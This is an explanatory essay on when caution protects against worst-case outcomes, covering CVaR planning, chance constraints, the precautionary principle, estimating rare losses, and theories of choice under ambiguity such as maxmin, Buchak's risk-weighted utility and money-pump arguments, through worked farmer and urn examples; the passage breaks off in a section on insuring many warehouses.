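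## When does caution fail to protect the tail?

Caution fails to protect the tail when it discourages people from looking for danger, targets the wrong measure of harm, replaces one danger with another, or relies on a poor estimate of rare losses. In each case the mean outcome can fall while the worst cases stay as bad or get worse. For example, the shop that ordered less stock because of its budgeted uncertainty set earned less on average and lost more when demand surged.

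### Avoiding information

Some cautious planning methods treat new information as a risk. *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) studies software agents that can give up some reward to get information before they act. In one example, conditions have a 90% chance of being safe. Acting gains 1 if they are safe and loses 1 if they are risky, while waiting gives zero. The agent can first run a test, which reduces its reward by 0.02. The test reads "calm" 90% of the time in safe conditions and 50% of the time in risky ones, and otherwise gives an alarm.

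The agent's score for an option is half its mean result plus half its average result in the worst 20% of cases. Acting at once has a mean result of 0.8. The worst 20% of cases are half losses and half gains, so they average zero and the score is 0.4. After a calm reading, which occurs 86% of the time, the chance of risky conditions falls to 5.8% and the score for acting rises to 0.651. After an alarm, the chance of risky conditions is 36%, and the agent's best option is to wait, which scores zero.

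An agent that simply averages these two scores values the test at

0.86 × 0.651 + 0.14 × 0 − 0.02 = 0.54,

so it runs the test. A "nested" agent applies its half-and-half formula again, this time to the scores themselves. Their mean is 0.56. The worst 20% of cases consist of all the alarms and a few of the calm readings, and average 0.195. Half of each comes to 0.378, or 0.358 after paying for the test. That is less than 0.4, so the nested agent acts at once.

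The nested agent marks the test down because an alarm would be bad news, even though the alarm is what lets it avoid the loss. It also applies its discount for risk twice, first to the danger that remains after a calm reading and then to the gap between the two readings. The final results of the two plans are:

| | Act at once | Test, then act only if calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean result | 0.80 | 0.74 |
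| Chance of the large loss | 10% | 5% |
| Average of the worst 10% of cases | −1.00 | −0.52 |
| Average of the worst 20% of cases | 0 | −0.22 |

Skipping the test doubles the chance of the large loss and makes the worst 10% of cases much worse. But it improves the worst 20%, because the test gives some false alarms that make the agent miss a gain. Whether the nested agent has harmed its tail therefore depends on whether the tail is defined as the worst 10% or the worst 20% of cases.

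Sengupta then compared the two methods on 300 random problems with a rare bad state. The agent could take a bold action that lost 2, 4 or 8 in that state, hedge, wait, or pay for readings from sensors, one of which could detect the danger. When both methods gave the tail a weight of only 25%, the nested agent did worse in the tail. Its CVaR, which Sengupta measures on gains as the average result in the worst 10% of cases, was about 0.10 lower, and it was a third more likely to lose at least half the maximum. It bought fewer sensor readings and still took the bold action.

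Nesting worked better with a heavier weight on a more extreme tail. With a weight of 50% on the worst 5% of cases, it raised the tail average by 0.024 and lowered the mean by 0.027 for agents that planned one step ahead. For agents that planned two steps ahead, it raised the tail average by 0.040 and lowered the mean by 0.037. With all the weight on the worst 5%, the nested agent always waited.

Nesting is useful because it guarantees that the plan that looks best at the start will still look best after each new piece of information. An agent that judges whole plans by their final results avoids penalizing information in this way, but it may want to abandon its plan halfway through.

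### The same tolerance can give different protection

Assessing each stage separately can also hide the risk in the total. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) compares two strategies that have the same 50% chance of using a unit of some resource at every stage. One follows a single coin toss throughout, while the other uses a new toss at each stage. Both use five units on average over ten stages, but the first has a 50% chance of using all ten, compared with 1 in 1,024 for the second.

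Kim and Jang therefore evaluate each strategy as a whole. They look for the one with the best outcome, such as the highest chance of survival, among those that meet a limit on total cost. They tested several versions of that limit in four environments where they could compute the true results of every strategy: a sepsis simulator, a tumour growth model, real intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, and jet engine maintenance.

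In the sepsis simulator, with a budget of 12 treatments, a rule based only on the estimated mean number of treatments chose strategies with a 42.7% chance of going over budget. A chance constraint with a 20% limit on that chance reduced it to 12.6%, but survival was 26.6 percentage points lower than under the best strategy whose mean number of treatments fitted the budget.

A CVaR limit on the worst 20% of cases is stricter than a 20% chance constraint, so it is misleading to compare the two rules at the same setting. Kim and Jang also compared them at settings that produced the same actual chance of an overrun:

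| | Overrun chance with a 20% chance constraint | Overrun chance with CVaR set at 20% | Average gap in outcome at equal overrun chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 9.6% | 2.4% | 0.21 points |
| Tumour | 10.6% | 1.4% | 0.58 points |
| Intensive care | 11.6% | 3.4% | 0.04 points |
| Maintenance | 6.0% | 1.2% | 4.9 points |

In sepsis, both rules lowered survival by 12.9 points when the chance of an overrun was 15%. Most of the apparent difference between them arose because "20%" meant something different under each rule. A hospital that switched from one rule to the other and kept the 20% figure would become much more cautious without intending to.

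Maintenance is the exception. At equal overrun chances, the CVaR rule did 4.9 points better than the chance constraint, and a rule that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean cost did 5.3 points better. But 23 of the 25 maintenance strategies tied for the best outcome, and both gaps came from one choice at a budget of three, where picking the wrong strategy loses 56 points. At that budget, the chance constraint selected a strategy with a 0.6% chance of an overrun, while the CVaR rule at its loosest setting selected one with a 23.8% chance. Averaging over budgets hides this difference. The comparison gives little reason to expect CVaR to do better in other maintenance problems.

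Kim and Jang recommend a chance constraint when all overruns are about equally bad, and CVaR when the harm grows with the size of the overrun, as it does with a lifetime dose limit.

### Protecting against regret

A cautious rule may also protect against regret, which is how much worse a decision turned out than the best choice in hindsight, rather than against bad results. In *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026) train prediction models to keep the CVaR of regret low, and they give an example in which this differs from keeping the CVaR of the result low. An ordinary road always takes 30 minutes. Another route takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a tunnel is open.

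| | Ordinary road | Tunnel route |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 30 | 36.5 |
| 90% CVaR of time | 30 | 40 |
| Mean regret | 2.5 | 9 |
| 90% CVaR of regret | 25 | 10 |

The largest regret comes from taking the ordinary road on a day when the tunnel is open. A driver who wants to avoid large regrets therefore takes the tunnel route, even though it is slower both on average and in its worst cases. This makes sense for someone who is judged against the best available choice, as some fund managers are, but an ambulance dispatcher would normally care about how long the trip takes.

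The training method gives extra weight to past cases in which the model's predictions led to high regret. Mandi and colleagues compared it with training for accurate predictions and with SPO+, a standard method that aims for low average regret. They used artificial data in which some options were attractive on average but occasionally very bad. The 90% CVaR of regret was:

| | Trained for accuracy | Trained for low average regret | Trained for low tail regret |
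|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a route | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Packing a knapsack | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Choosing a portfolio | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Aiming for low average regret rather than accurate predictions doubled the tail regret in two of the three problems. On standard data without occasional disasters, the two regret-based methods gave almost identical results. In a scheduling problem with added swings in electricity prices, the new method's tail regret was about 5% lower than SPO+'s.

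Mandi and colleagues describe the mean regret of SPO+ as low but give no figures for it, so it is unclear how much average performance the method gives up for its protection. The way they built the data suggests the loss could be substantial. Some roads had a tenth of their usual cost in 80% of cases and three times their usual cost in the rest. Such a road averages 68% of its usual cost, so a driver who avoids it for a road at the usual cost faces an average cost nearly 50% higher.

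### Precautions that create other risks

A precaution against one danger can increase another, as when the ban on chemical B led its users to switch to the more dangerous chemical A. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this point to object to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which appears in various forms in at least 14 international documents. He accepts weak versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Strong versions require strict controls on anything that poses a plausible risk to health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are expensive.

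Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each option carries some risk. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also delays drugs that would save lives. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Some substitutes for asbestos also cause cancer. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. New technologies and vivid accidents attract attention, while the benefits lost to a ban are easy to miss.

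In 2001, US officials were debating whether to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Sunstein estimates that the change would save 5 to 112 lives a year and cost over $200 million a year. The head of EPA warned that the cost of treatment had already forced some water companies in the West and Midwest to close, leaving residents to dig wells with worse water. Natural arsenic there could reach 700 parts per billion. If risk is proportional to dose, as EPA assumed, moving one person from 50 to 700 would add as much risk as moving about 16 people from 50 to 10 would remove.

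But the risks a precaution creates may be small. Few households might end up with such wells, and the extra benzene that critics expected from low-lead petrol turned out to matter little. Sunstein also notes that some regulations reduce risks they were not aimed at. His argument is a good reason to count the risks of a precaution, but doesn't show that precautions usually backfire.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that he has refuted only an extreme version. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel builds each version from three parts: a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. He adds that a version must not recommend a precaution that it would also recommend against. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, he favors the cheaper ones.

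Other defenders limit the principle to extreme harms. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note growing support for a version that covers only possible catastrophes. They credit Stephen Gardiner with an influential early form, based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner would choose the option with the best worst case only when reliable probabilities are missing, the other options could end in disaster, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option secures. Rupert Read and colleagues, according to LSE's *Risky Business* blog, would let the principle settle a question only when the possible harm is systemic and global. The philosopher Hopster would apply it to realistic threats for which cost–benefit analysis gives no answer.

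These limits remove much of the paralysis. If climate change could be a global catastrophe but a reactor accident would be a regional disaster, a principle limited to global catastrophes restricts coal and allows nuclear power. Many people expect precaution to do the opposite. If both could be catastrophic, Steel's consistency requirement rules out banning either energy source when the ban would increase use of the other, so the country would have to find a third source or use less energy.

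The narrower principle achieves this partly by applying to fewer decisions. It does not cover the arsenic limit or the testing of an ordinary drug, since neither choice risks a catastrophe, so regulators would still have to weigh the risks on each side of those decisions.

### Estimating rare losses

Even a rule that targets the right risk depends on an estimate of the tail, and rare losses provide little data for estimating it. If a loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each independent trial, the typical relative error in its estimated frequency is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of losses.

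| Trials | Expected losses | Chance of seeing none | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

An analyst needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the loss even once, and about 100,000 to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10%. If each trial is a year of floods or financial crises, no such record exists. The flood firm has the same problem, even though the danger it faces is much more common. After a century without an extreme flood, the upper 95% confidence limit on the annual chance is still 3%. The firm should buy its policy if the chance is above 2.5%, and the century of records can't rule that out.

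The average size of rare losses is even harder to estimate. Suppose 90% of these losses are 100 and 10% are 2,000, for an average of 290. An analyst who sees ten of them has a 35% chance of seeing only the smaller kind, and would then estimate the average at 100.

Analysts often deal with the shortage of data by fitting a curve to ordinary results and extending it. The estimate then depends on which curve they choose. For example, a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one (Student's t with four degrees of freedom) can be scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation. The chance of a loss more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean is then 5% under the normal distribution and 4% under the t, an expected difference of one loss in 100 observations. Beyond 3.09 standard deviations, the chance is 1 in 1,000 under the normal distribution and 6 in 1,000 under the t.

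Choosing among options by their estimated tails makes estimation errors more dangerous, because the choice tends to favor options whose risk was underestimated (the optimizer's curse). Suppose 20 options each have a true risk of 3 in 1,000, and an analyst runs 1,000 trials of each. There is a 64% chance that at least one option will show no losses. In Kim and Jang's tests, the average chance of an overrun stayed within the chosen limit in all 520 combinations of environment, limit and budget for which the chance constraint found a strategy. But at some settings, up to 47.9% of individual recommendations had a chance of overrun above the limit.

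More data can't correct a faulty model. One regression model in the intensive-care environment underestimated costs by 5% on average, but its errors for individual strategies ranged from 28% too low to 79% too high. The chance constraint was set to limit the chance of an overrun to 20%, but strategies selected using this model had a true chance of up to 32.4%.

If the cost data are independent samples of the true costs, Kim and Jang can at least bound the sampling error. With n samples of cost for each of m strategies, there is a 95% probability that every estimated overrun chance is within

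√(ln(40m) ÷ 2n)

of the true one. They apply this to a trial of notifications in an alcohol-reduction app, with 349 participants and 17 strategies, where the allowance for error is about 10 percentage points. To guarantee a 20% limit, an analyst would therefore have to aim for about 10%.

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the same allowance is about 100 times the limit, so no target is strict enough. Shrinking the allowance to 0.1 percentage points would take more than three million participants. Bounds designed for rare events need far less data, but 349 people are still too few. Even if a strategy had no overruns among them, the upper 95% confidence bound on its risk would be almost 9 in 1,000.

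## Is it rational to give up expected value for a better worst case?

Nearly every theory of rational choice allows people to accept less money on average for a better worst case. The theories differ on whether people may also accept less utility on average, where utility measures how much each result matters to the person choosing. Expected utility theory, the standard account, never allows this. Rival theories do, either because the odds are uncertain or because bad outcomes deserve extra weight. The main weakness of these rivals is that they can lead people to abandon their own plans or pay to avoid free information.

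Suppose a farmer can plant barley, which earns $45,000 in any weather, or rice, which earns $100,000 in a wet year and $10,000 in a dry one. Her best estimate of the chance of a wet year is 50%, but she finds anything from 30% to 70% plausible. Rice earns $55,000 on average if the chance is 50%, $37,000 if it is 30% and $73,000 if it is 70%. Rice and barley earn the same on average if the chance is about 39%. If she plants barley, the price of caution is the $10,000 more that rice would earn on average at her best estimate.

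### What expected utility allows

Expected utility theory ranks options by

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

where u(x) is the utility of a result x and p is its probability. If every dollar matters equally to the farmer, she plants rice. But if she has debts, the first $45,000 may matter much more to her than the next. Suppose her utility is the square root of her earnings. Rice then gives her

0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √10 = 6.58,

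and barley gives her √45 = 6.71, so she plants barley. She earns less on average but has more utility on average. To her, rice is worth the same as a certain 43.3. (With logarithmic utility, which amounts to maximizing growth, it would be worth only 31.6.) In every case she uses the best estimate of 50%, and the width of the range around it makes no difference.

A curved utility function can't plausibly explain caution about small sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. If an expected utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. This is because each refusal implies that an extra dollar is worth at least 9% less to someone $210 richer. After 100 such steps,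 or $21,000, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as it is now, so no prize could make up for the loss. People who turn down small gambles must have some other reason, or they are making a mistake.

### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) presents the best-known challenge to expected utility theory. It describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

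| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) explains that the first preference implies that they consider red more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, whatever the person's utility function.

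These choices break the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of his version of expected utility theory. Under this principle, if two options give the same result outside some event, the choice between them should depend only on what happens within that event. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing for a yellow ball. Adding a $100 payout for yellow to each gives the other two bets, and since the addition is the same, it shouldn't reverse the preference. Savage himself made the common choices when Ellsberg tested him.

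The independence axiom is a similar requirement for known probabilities. Someone who prefers lottery L to lottery M should also prefer a 10% chance of L to a 10% chance of M if the other 90% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same should hold for any other percentage above zero.

Real choices fit the urn example less neatly. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets, each paying out in one of three states. As with the urn, one state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two had unknown probabilities that summed to 2/3. The participants' choices were as consistent with expected utility as those in a matching experiment with known probabilities.

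A model in which people weigh the worst and best distributions explained 43% of participants better, while a model that uses a single set of odds but doesn't assume expected utility explained 45% of them better. The typical participant gave the worst distribution only slightly more weight than the best. Strict worst-case reasoning therefore describes few people, though this doesn't show how people ought to choose.

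### Rules for uncertain odds

The maxmin rule accounts for the common choices by using a set of distributions in place of one. It values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set C:

min over p in C of Eₚ[u].

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the computational counterpart of this rule. In the urn, the lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for red or yellow, and 2/3 for black or yellow. Ranking the bets by these chances gives the common preferences. To compare the rules for the farmer, we assume from here on that every dollar matters equally to her. Under maxmin, she values rice at 37 and plants barley. She would switch to rice if new evidence raised the bottom of her range above 39%.

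*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives axioms for the rule. It keeps the independence axiom only for mixtures with an option whose result is certain, and adds an axiom called uncertainty aversion. Under this axiom, if two options are equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. For example, betting on black and betting on yellow could each have a zero chance of winning. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a chance of exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Because the coin removes the ambiguity, a maxmin decision-maker prefers tossing it to choosing either bet outright.

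Maxmin ignores everything but the least favourable distribution, so several rules soften it. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight w to the lowest expected value and 1 − w to the highest:

37w + 73(1 − w).

The farmer plants barley only if w is above 78%. Ellsberg preferred to combine the lowest value with the best estimate, as Hodges and Lehmann had proposed for statistics. Under this rule, the farmer with confidence ρ in her best estimate values rice at 55ρ + 37(1 − ρ) and plants barley if ρ is below 44%.

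A more permissive approach lets her choose any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Rice is best above 39% and barley below it, so she may plant either. This avoids excessive pessimism but doesn't help her decide.

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. It picks the option with the smallest value of

max over states s of (best result available in s − result of the option in s).

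The farmer would regret planting rice by 35 in a dry year and barley by 55 in a wet year, so she plants rice, although the rule sounds cautious. Her choice can also depend on a crop she doesn't plant. If she could also grow millet, which earns 100 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, her largest regret would be 90 with rice, 55 with barley and 100 with millet, so she would switch to barley.

The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, uses every plausible distribution. It ranks options by

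E_μ[φ(E_π[u])].

Here π is a possible distribution, μ gives the probability that each π is correct, and φ is a function that curves downwards if the person dislikes ambiguity. Suppose the farmer thinks that chances of 30% and 70% are equally likely to be right, and uses φ(x) = −e^(−ax). With a = 0.05, she values rice the same as a guaranteed 47.8, so she plants it. With a = 0.1, she values it the same as a guaranteed 43.7, so she plants barley. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility with a 50% chance.

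The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a nominal model, q, that may be wrong. Their rule considers every other distribution but adds a penalty that grows with its distance from q:

min over p of {Eₚ[u] + λR(p‖q)}, where R(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

A large λ means the decision-maker trusts the model. With a nominal chance of 50%, the farmer plants barley if λ is below about 98. At that value, the minimizing distribution has a 29% chance of a wet year. Rice earns 35.7 on average under that distribution, and the penalty adds 9.3, for a total of 45, the same as barley.

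*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) combines this penalty with maxmin. The decision-maker has a set of "structured" models with some scientific basis but fears that none of them is right. She therefore also considers all other distributions, called "unstructured", but only as a "protective belt" around the set. Each carries a penalty based on its distance from the nearest structured model. If the farmer's structured models are the chances from 30% to 70%, then with λ at 98 she values rice at 29.5, compared with 37 under maxmin. As λ rises without limit, the unstructured distributions stop affecting her choice and the rule becomes maxmin.

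Some of these models also rule out preferences that seem reasonable. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example with three prizes that have utilities of 0, ½ and 1. In one urn, the chances of the two lower prizes are unclear. In the other, the chances of the two higher prizes are unclear. A person might well mind the ambiguity less when it concerns the better prizes. But maxmin, the smooth model and Hansen and Sargent's rule must rank the two urns equally, because they depend only on expected utilities, which are the same for both.

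### Caution when the odds are known

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. In risk-weighted expected utility, attitude to risk is a third ingredient alongside utilities and probabilities. For an option with two results, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the chance of the better result and r is a function that rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of the better result has a weight of 25%, so the farmer values rice at 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 32.5 and plants barley. With more than two results, each step up from the worst counts in proportion to r of the chance of doing at least that well.

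The farmer's choices under the main rules are:

| Rule | Value of rice | Choice | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean money | 55 | Rice | A chance of a wet year below 39% |
| Expected utility, square root | 43.3 | Barley | Barley earning less than 43.3 |
| Maxmin, 30% to 70% | 37 | Barley | A lowest chance above 39% |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 55 | Rice | A weight on the worst above 78% |
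| Minimax regret | – | Rice | Barley earning more than 55 |
| Smooth ambiguity, a = 0.1 | 43.7 | Barley | a below 0.08 |
| Hansen and Sargent, λ = 50 | 37.0 | Barley | λ above 98 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 32.5 | Barley | r(50%) above 39% |

Buchak's rule can explain the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. But most also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.10 × u($5m) is larger than 0.11 × u($1m), and the second implies that it is smaller.

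If r(p) = p² and $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million, the options in the first pair score 0.020 and 0.012. In the second pair, the certain million scores 1 and the lottery scores 0.990, so the scores match the common preference in both pairs.

Defenders of expected utility also explain the Allais preferences by arguing that getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a lottery that one would probably have lost anyway. If these are different outcomes, the preferences break no axiom. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that expected utility theory can capture the preferences that Buchak defends. Buchak (2015), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that it can't. The danger in Pettigrew's approach is that if defenders can redescribe outcomes whenever someone breaks an axiom, the theory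 doesn't rule out any preferences.

Oddly, Buchak's rule can lead someone to give up value to avoid a coin toss between two options she likes equally. With r(p) = p², the farmer is indifferent between rice and a certain 32.5. If a coin toss decides which she gets, she has a 25% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 32.5 and a 25% chance of 10. She values this at only 26.9, so she would give up as much as 5.6 to avoid the toss. *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) criticises the rule for allowing this, but also rejects expected utility theory as too restrictive.

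Repetition further weakens the case for Buchak's rule. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that rational agents should evaluate long courses of action rather than single gambles, and that agents who follow the rule would then make nearly the same choices as those who maximize expected utility. Suppose each year independently has a known 50% chance of being wet. If the farmer has to choose one crop for six seasons, she values rice at 44.8 a season and plants barley. For seven seasons she values rice at 45.6 and plants it, and for 100 seasons she values it at 52.5, close to its mean of 55.

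Thoma's argument doesn't apply in the same way to ambiguity. If the true chance of a wet year is 30%, it is 30% every year, and rice averages 37 however long the farmer grows it. A maxmin farmer therefore has the same reason for caution after 100 seasons as after one, unless she has learned something about the odds from the weather.

*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) extends Buchak's rule in the other direction, towards extreme caution. The simplest worst-case rule compares options only by their worst possible result, so it treats a 1% chance of ruin the same as a 99% chance. Easwaran gives the worst result infinite weight but still counts the others, so a smaller chance of ruin is better when the possible results are the same. Under this rule, the farmer would plant barley even if the chance of a dry year were one in a million.

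### Paying not to know

A maxmin decision-maker can lose money for certain through a series of trades that each look good at the time. Suppose she holds the bet on red or yellow. A dealer draws a ball, keeps it hidden and offers to charge her $10 to switch to a bet on black or yellow. She accepts because switching raises her lowest expected winnings from $33 to $67.

The dealer now tells her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win, and she has wasted $10. If it isn't, the ball is red or black. She updates each distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, which leaves the chance of red between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. She now prefers to bet on red, so she pays another $10 to swap back. Whatever the ball's colour, she would have done better to keep her first bet.

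If she foresees this, she has a reason to avoid the news. She values the bet on black or yellow at $67, but she knows she will switch to red if she learns that the ball isn't yellow. Hearing the news would therefore leave her with the equivalent of a bet on red or yellow, which she values at $33, so she would pay up to $33 to stop the dealer from telling her anything. The nested planner that skipped its test similarly avoided possible bad news.

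An expected utility maximizer has no reason to refuse free information, because someone who can ignore it can't expect to do worse by hearing it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) sets out the conditions for the result, which are that the choice must not affect the odds and the person's plans must stay consistent over time. The result can fail for people who use a set of probabilities rather than a single probability. The paper extends the question from learning about the world to refining one's own values, and finds substantial expected benefits even for opponents in fierce conflict.

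Maxmin shares this problem with other rules that violate the sure-thing principle. Machina and Siniscalchi describe a tight link between that principle and dynamic consistency, which means carrying out the plan one judged best at the start. Without the principle, there is no unique way to update preferences after news, and every way of updating them produces inconsistent plans in some cases. Critics raise the same objections to Buchak's rule, including that it can lead people to refuse free information.

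*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends the axioms of expected utility, including independence, by showing how people who violate them can end up paying for nothing. On his blog, the philosopher Alexander Pruss describes an argument of this kind, in which someone who violates independence regrets a choice however a coin lands and would pay to undo it. He finds the argument "fairly convincing" but still thinks independence is false.

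### Can planning or a different set of odds solve the problem?

A decision-maker who looks ahead can avoid the dealer's trap by refusing the first swap. But she still loses out, because she keeps a bet that she values at $33 when a better one is available for $10.

She could also buy the bet on black or yellow and keep it after learning that the ball isn't yellow. This plan gives her the higher value she wanted at the start, but once she gets the news she would rather bet on red, so she has to act against her current preference. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against this "resolute" choice. Resolute choice seems easier to defend for an agency that can bind itself to a published rule than for a person whose only reason to keep the plan is having made it.

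A decision-maker can also choose the set of distributions so that the conflict never arises. For example, she can let the chance that the ball isn't yellow vary from 1/3 to 1, and separately let the chance of red given that it isn't yellow vary from 1/3 to 1. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for red or yellow and zero for black or yellow. She prefers red or yellow from the start, so the news no longer reverses her choice. But to be consistent in this way she has to ignore her knowledge that only 30 balls are red, because the set includes a distribution in which every ball is red.

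In other problems, a set of distributions that avoids the conflict does fit what people know. If the urn held 30 yellow balls and 60 that were red or black, learning whether the ball was yellow would reveal nothing about the mix of red and black, so there would be no conflict. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves more generally that, for a restricted class of sets, a decision-maker who applies a worst-case rule after seeing the data still finds more informative experiments more valuable. The aversion to information therefore depends on the set of distributions as well as the rule.

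The remaining reply is that rationality doesn't require the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a representation theorem shows only what follows if people satisfy the axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that people should satisfy the axioms, but these arguments rest on further assumptions that may be false. In the dealer's case, for example, we have to assume that she judges each trade separately from the rest of her plan. *On The Independence Axiom*, another online essay, argues that people can give up independence without becoming irrational or exploitable.

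These replies show that a cautious person isn't necessarily easy to exploit, but such a person must still break plans, stick to plans that no longer look best, or sometimes avoid information. Maximizing expected utility avoids all three problems, but it requires the farmer to treat a 50% estimate based on thin evidence exactly like the 50% chance of a fair coin.

### Belief or device?

The theories also differ over what a cautious probability is. In expected utility theory, the probability is a belief, and the farmer's is 50%. Buchak's rule keeps that belief and uses 25% as a decision weight in the calculation for rice, so a farmer who follows the rule can still truthfully say that a wet year is 50% likely.

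Under maxmin, the farmer may believe that the chance lies between 30% and 70%, and 30% is just the figure she uses to choose whether to plant rice. If she believed the chance was 30%, she would use that figure for every crop, but for a crop that did well in dry years she would use 70%. Similarly, someone judging bets on the urn uses a zero chance of black for one bet and a zero chance of yellow for another, while knowing that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow. Ellsberg described people as acting this way "without actually expecting the worst".

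Hansen and Sargent's rule shows the difference even more clearly. With λ at 98, the least favourable distribution for rice has a 29% chance of a wet year. If the farmer planted twice as much, so that she earned either 200 or 20, that chance would fall to 14%. Planting more doesn't change the weather, so neither number can be her belief about it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' distinction applies here too, since the decision-maker takes the structured models seriously as descriptions of the world and uses other models only for protection.

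The smooth ambiguity model tries to separate beliefs, represented by μ, from dislike of ambiguity, represented by φ. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as a key feature of their model. In *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, Epstein (2010) disputes the separation with thought experiments that raise problems for the model's foundations.

Choices alone may not reveal which kind of caution a person has. When every dollar matters equally, the value in Hansen and Sargent's rule equals

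−λ ln E_q[e^(−x/λ)].

This ranks options exactly as expected utility would for someone who trusts the nominal model and has the utility function −e^(−x/λ). A farmer who doubts the forecast can therefore make the same choices as one who trusts it and dislikes risk. Nehring (2016) makes the general point that formal inference alone can't recover a person's beliefs from purely behavioural data.

The distinction matters when someone passes the number on. Suppose the farmer tells a neighbour that the chance of a wet year is 30%, the figure she used for rice. The neighbour is choosing between barley and sorghum, which earns 75 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one. At 30%, sorghum appears to earn 55.5 on average, so the neighbour plants it. At the best estimate of 50%, it earns 42.5, less than barley, and at 70% it earns only 29.5. The neighbour has taken a gamble based on a figure that was chosen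 to be cautious about rice. If the farmer had reported a best estimate of 50% and a range of 30% to 70%, the neighbour could have worked out that her own worst case was a wet year.

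## How should a decision-maker choose how much caution to buy?

Caution is most valuable when a decision is rare, when losses occur together or can't be undone, when a few extreme losses make up much of the average, and when the odds come from an untested model. A decision-maker who faces thousands of small, independent risks with well-tested odds can usually go by the mean. Between these extremes, the decision-maker has to judge how much of the mean outcome to give up to reduce the risk of extreme losses.

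### Repetition and shared error

Suppose the flood firm owns 10,000 warehouses instead of one, and floods at different sites are independent. Good and bad luck then largely cancel, and the standard deviation of the average loss falls by a factor of √10,000, or 100. The policy still raises the mean loss per warehouse from 2.2 to 3.4 (in thousands of dollars), but its effect on the worst 5% of years depends on how the sites are related:

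| Average loss per warehouse in the worst 5% of years | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| One warehouse | 34 | 20 |
| 10,000 warehouses, independent floods, known odds | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 warehouses, independent floods, shared error in the odds | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 warehouses that all flood together | 34 | 20 |

If floods are independent and their odds are known, the uninsured firm does better than an insured one even in its bad years, so it has no reason to buy the policy.

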